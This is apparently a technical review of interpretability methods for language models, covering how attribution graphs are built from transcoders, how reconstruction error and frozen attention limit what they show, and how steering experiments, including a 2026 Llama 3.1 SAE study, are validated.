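Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas accounting for half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison favours the nodes, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because a single error node is a whole vector of unlabelled numbers. Without the residual-stream error nodes, even large circuits were much less faithful. The circuit they interpreted by hand, for phrases like "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that the interpretable part of the circuit depends on an uninterpreted remainder.

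Ablating only a few of the identified nodes eliminated the network's performance on the task, even with every reconstruction error left in place. This is good evidence that the nodes are necessary on these prompts, but the interpreted circuit by itself restores only about a fifth of the behaviour. It's also unclear whether latents are needed for this task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control behaviour on the same benchmark, and neurons have no reconstruction error.

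### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace all of a network's MLPs at once and use the result to draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how the network gets from one prompt to one next token. They build it in six steps:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder. Its latents at layer $\ell'$ read the residual stream there and help to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. With $a^{\ell'}$ for the latents' values, the prediction at layer $\ell$ is $\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \leq \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$.
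2. They substitute $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ for the real output $y^{\ell}$ at every layer, which gives the replacement model.
3. They run the original network on one prompt and store its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream. Both stay fixed from here on.
4. At every layer and token position, they add the error $y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$ from that run as a constant. The result is the *local replacement model*, whose activations and output on this prompt are exactly those of the original.
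5. They calculate how much each active latent $s$ contributes to the input of each later latent $t$. The contribution is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, because fixing the attention patterns and rescaling factors has made these connections linear. The graph shows the contributions as edges between tokens, latents, errors and possible next tokens.
6. They prune the graph, typically to a tenth of its nodes, and group latents with similar roles by hand.

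Error nodes send edges to other nodes but receive none. Nothing in the graph explains where they come from.

### Why the match holds on one prompt only

The exact match in step 4 means little. For example, suppose an MLP computes $2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ and the transcoder has learned $\text{ReLU}(x)$. On the chosen prompt, $x = 3$, the MLP outputs 4, the transcoder outputs 3, and the error is 1.

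| $x$ | Original MLP | Transcoder | Transcoder + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the prompt) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If an edit to an earlier layer lowers $x$ from 3 to 1, the original output falls by 4, but the local replacement model predicts a fall of 2. At $x = 2$, the transcoder's output would have been exactly right without the added constant. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which builds the same kind of model from single-layer transcoders, states that the model behaves like the original only on the given input.

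Matching the prompt is no evidence that the latents are right, because any transcoder would pass that test. One that always output zero would have an error of 4, and $0 + 4$ is also a perfect match.

The error corrects the output's value but not its slope, which is 2 for the MLP at $x = 3$ and 1 for the transcoder. In a real network, the slopes form a matrix. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared these matrices for one layer of Gemma 3 4B and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between transcoder and MLP. When they excluded latents that closely match a single neuron, the similarity fell to about 0.05. These figures concern very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger interventions.

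### Agreement and the share of influence from errors

Without the error terms, how closely the replacement model agrees with the original depends on the transcoder's accuracy. Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They tested only prompts that the original answers correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still reported about 50% agreement for full replacement.

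Other reported figures are hard to compare with this one. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts from the tasks it studies, and concludes that poor reconstruction can't explain its results at that size. Such a figure is informative only if it was measured without the error terms, since adding them makes agreement automatic. For image models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that replacing late layers kept performance close to the original, but replacing all layers at all positions degraded it.

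For the graph itself, the share of influence on the answer that starts at error nodes is more relevant. Ameisen and colleagues' *replacement score* is the share that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens instead. Their more lenient *completeness score* gives partial credit for each node whose direct inputs come from something other than errors. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence started at errors. With single-layer transcoders, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

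The replacement score falls faster because each step towards the output can introduce more error. If 80% of the input at each step comes from non-error nodes, about 51% of the influence along three-step paths avoids error nodes. A transcoder that makes paths shorter will tend to score better, whether or not the original network's paths are short. In one comparison, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with single-layer ones. As a rough calculation, $0.80^{2.3}$ is 0.60 and $0.78^{3.7}$ is 0.40, close to the two replacement scores, so path length could account for most of the difference between them.

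Neither score measures a share of the causal effect, because both are computed from the absolute values of the edges. Suppose a latent receives +10 and −10 from two other latents and +1 from an error node. The error node counts for 1/21 of the influence, or about 5%, but removing it would reduce the total input from +1 to zero.

Reconstruction errors sometimes hide the whole mechanism behind a behaviour. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model, a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. Researchers from five organisations reproduced many of the original findings in small open models, and in a 2025 review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, they also report that errors often block the important paths. When they fine-tuned a GPT-2 transcoder to match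 the network's output better, the KL divergence of the replacement model fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score, which measures how complete the graphs are, also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Frozen attention patterns leave another gap, which neither score reflects. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because of latents active on option B. It didn't show how the model identified B as correct, because that happened when the model computed where to attend. The research group OpenMOSS has since replaced attention as well as the MLPs, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, offers the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. These graphs include attention, but they represent it with another trained approximation.

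### From the replacement model to the original

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas.

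The graph directly supports the claim that the local replacement model's Texas latents contribute a certain amount to "Austin" on this prompt. The claim that Haiku itself reaches "Austin" by first representing Texas is a natural-mechanism claim about a different network. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat graphs as hypotheses and test them by editing the original model.

These edits keep the reconstruction error and span several layers. The researcher changes a latent's contribution to the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, holds those outputs fixed, and lets the later layers of the original network recompute. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but left the latents for saying a capital mostly unchanged. Replacing the Texas latents with California latents, found on a prompt about Oakland, made Haiku answer "Sacramento".

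Some of these confirmations are automatic. If the graph shows that latent A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, then suppressing A will nearly always weaken B, because the graph and the experiment use the same linear connection between them. The informative results are the changes in C and in the word. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues consider the model's output the most important evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar point about the "Sacramento" test, which is partly independent of the replacement because the latents belong to the transcoder but the original model produces the answer.

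Ameisen and colleagues also removed each latent in turn over 20 prompts and compared the effect on later latents with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, though part of this may reflect the automatic agreement. They also applied the same small perturbations to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. These results therefore support claims about one step in a graph better than claims about a long chain of steps.

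Even successful edits can produce results that differ in detail from what a graph predicts. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

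Lindsey and colleagues describe their validation by feature steering as very coarse. They usually edited whole groups of latents, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and adjusted the strength of the edit. In one graph, suppressing a group to −1 times its natural value had little effect, but suppressing it to −5 times did have an effect. Being able to make these choices makes it easier to find a confirming result. They limited this freedom somewhat by fixing their groups and labels before measuring anything. Their examples are still selected successes, since the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

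### A perfect reconstruction that skips a step

Cross-layer transcoders have a specific weakness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that they can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts. The test network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ *and* $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

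$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

The second layer computes the answer, $i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$.

According to a LessWrong post about the same work, the trained transcoder reconstructed both layers with zero error on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents acted as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. Every error node would therefore be empty, even though the circuit was wrong.

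On the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, both $e$ and $g$ are 1, so $i = 1$. If we set $e$ to zero, $i$ falls to 0 in the original network. In the transcoder, $i$ doesn't depend on $e$, so it stays at 1 unless the edit activates a second-layer latent.

The training objective encourages such shortcuts, because writing to later layers from a latent that is already active adds little to the loss, whereas activating another latent adds more. Evidence from language models is consistent with this but indirect. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while single-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. In the cross-layer transcoder's graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the output came from the first two layers. However, the true circuits are unknown,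 and real networks may do more of their work in early layers than single-layer transcoders suggest.

A claim that a model works something out in two steps is false if the model uses one, even if both methods always give the same answer. One commenter objected that this kind of unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. That is reasonable only if the goal is to predict the network's answers.

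### Steering strength and dose-response curves

Many validation experiments push latents well outside their natural range. Templeton and colleagues clamped latents to up to 10 times their maximum. Ameisen and colleagues often had to use negative values, or values far above a latent's typical ones, to change the output. Ameisen's group suspects that their edits capture only part of each mechanism, and that larger edits compensate for the rest. They may well be right, for instance if the reconstruction error contains part of the feature, but a large edit might also work through a hidden pathway.

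A dose-response curve, which shows the output at many strengths, can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a latent never exceeds 5 on ordinary text and has the value 3 on the current prompt. The table shows how much the latent adds to the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" in two made-up networks.

| Latent | Network A: $0.5z$ | Network B: $\text{ReLU}(z - 8)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
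| 3 (on this prompt) | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 (natural maximum) | 2.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 50 | 25 | 42 |

Clamping the latent to 50 strongly promotes "Rome" in both networks, and more strongly in B. Only A uses the latent at natural strengths. Someone who tested only $z = 50$ could correctly claim that the latent can control the output of either network, but would have no evidence about which network they were studying.

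The part of the curve relevant to natural use runs from zero to the latent's actual value on the prompt. If lowering the latent within that range gradually weakens the answer, the network probably responds to the direction at ordinary strengths. The researcher also needs to show that the latent is active on ordinary prompts where the behaviour occurs, and that a random direction of the same length has less effect. Even then, the curve doesn't show what the direction represents.

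The curves should show individual prompts as well as the average. If the answer flips at a steering strength of 6 on one prompt, 7 on another and 8 on a third, the average success rate will rise gradually even though each answer changes abruptly.

High strengths have another side effect in networks that rescale the residual stream. In the earlier three-dimensional example, clamping changed (4, 3, 1) to (50.5, 3, 1). If the next layer rescales the activation to length 1, the second coordinate drops from 0.59 to 0.06, although the clamp did not change it directly. A strong clamp is therefore fat-handed even if its direction is perfect, because the rescaling shrinks the rest of the activation.

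The position of an edit can also be a useful control. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, latents for words that could end the second line, such as "rabbit", can become active at the end of the first. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those latents and added one for "green" at different positions. The edit changed the final word only when applied at the line break, where the planning latents are naturally active. This is better evidence of a planning mechanism than a strong effect at an arbitrary position would be, although the strength of the added latent still matters. In the experiments with Dallas, some replacements for Texas, particularly those that weren't US states, needed larger injections than others.

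### The 2026 stress test on Llama 3.1

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Templeton and colleagues' results in Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. They succeeded in much of this. A latent for coffee in layer 18 activated on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and activated more strongly on sentences closer to the topic. Steering with a coefficient of 2 changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. More abstract latents, for sadness and for hypothetical statements, also had the expected effects at coefficients of 10 and 15.

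The main text describes the edit as adding a multiple of the latent's current output, but in the appendix the coefficient multiplies the latent's direction. Only the appendix's description fits the drinks example, because the coffee latent is presumably zero on that prompt, so adding a multiple of its output would change nothing. Since the coefficients are not scaled to each latent's maximum natural activation, a coefficient of 15 may be modest for one latent and extreme for another.

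Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to make the text chaotic in early layers, and had little effect in late ones. Ronge and colleagues base this on inspecting examples, not on systematic measurement. Latents with the same label also behaved differently across layers. One labeled "references to coffee" in layer 29 responded to the letters "coff", and suppressing it on a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin".

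Small changes in strength sometimes had odd effects:

| Latent's label | Coefficient | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis ("My favorite sport is") | 0 | Baseball |
| | 1 | Soccer |
| | 2 | Tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health ("My favorite drink is") | 5 | Coffee |
| | 6 | Hot tea, then coffee |
| | 8 | Hot tea, then coffee, with faulty syntax |

Random sampling may explain the soccer result. Ronge and colleagues sampled text at a temperature of 0.5 with a fixed random seed, so the model did not always choose the most likely word. A coefficient of 1 could have raised the probability of "tennis", as intended, while a slight shift in the other probabilities led the model to sample "soccer". Measuring the logit of "tennis" at each steering strength would show whether this happened. The switch from coffee to tea could have a similar explanation, though the damaged syntax suggests that the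 edit was also becoming too strong.

Some labels also didn't match how the latents responded in different contexts. A latent labelled as exposure to hazards was just as active on "exposure" in the photographic sense, and suppressing it removed the word there too. Another, labelled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was active on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone. Five coffee latents in layer 18 had different labels, but Ronge and colleagues couldn't tell them apart by testing them on words chosen to fit each label.

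These failures may reflect the particular SAEs. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that the inconsistency across layers might come from training a separate SAE on each one. Each of their SAEs also has about a thousandth as many latents as Templeton and colleagues' largest, so a single latent may have to cover both kinds of exposure. Some of the failures are only in the labels, which a language model wrote. The "coff" latent responded to those letters and controlled whether the model wrote them, so its behaviour was quite consistent.

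Larger SAEs may not solve the problem. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku twelve prompts that it completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Their latents also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. It would help to repeat the tests in Llama with SAEs of other sizes and seeds, and with a tennis direction found without an SAE. If the odd results persisted with all of these, the SAEs probably wouldn't be the cause.

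Ronge and colleagues chose examples to show that failures are easy to find, so their study doesn't estimate how common failures are. But it does give a reason not to assume that a latent will steer reliably because its label sounds right. Anyone who wants to control Llama 3.1 with these SAEs faces the same problem whether the fault lies in the SAEs or in steering itself.
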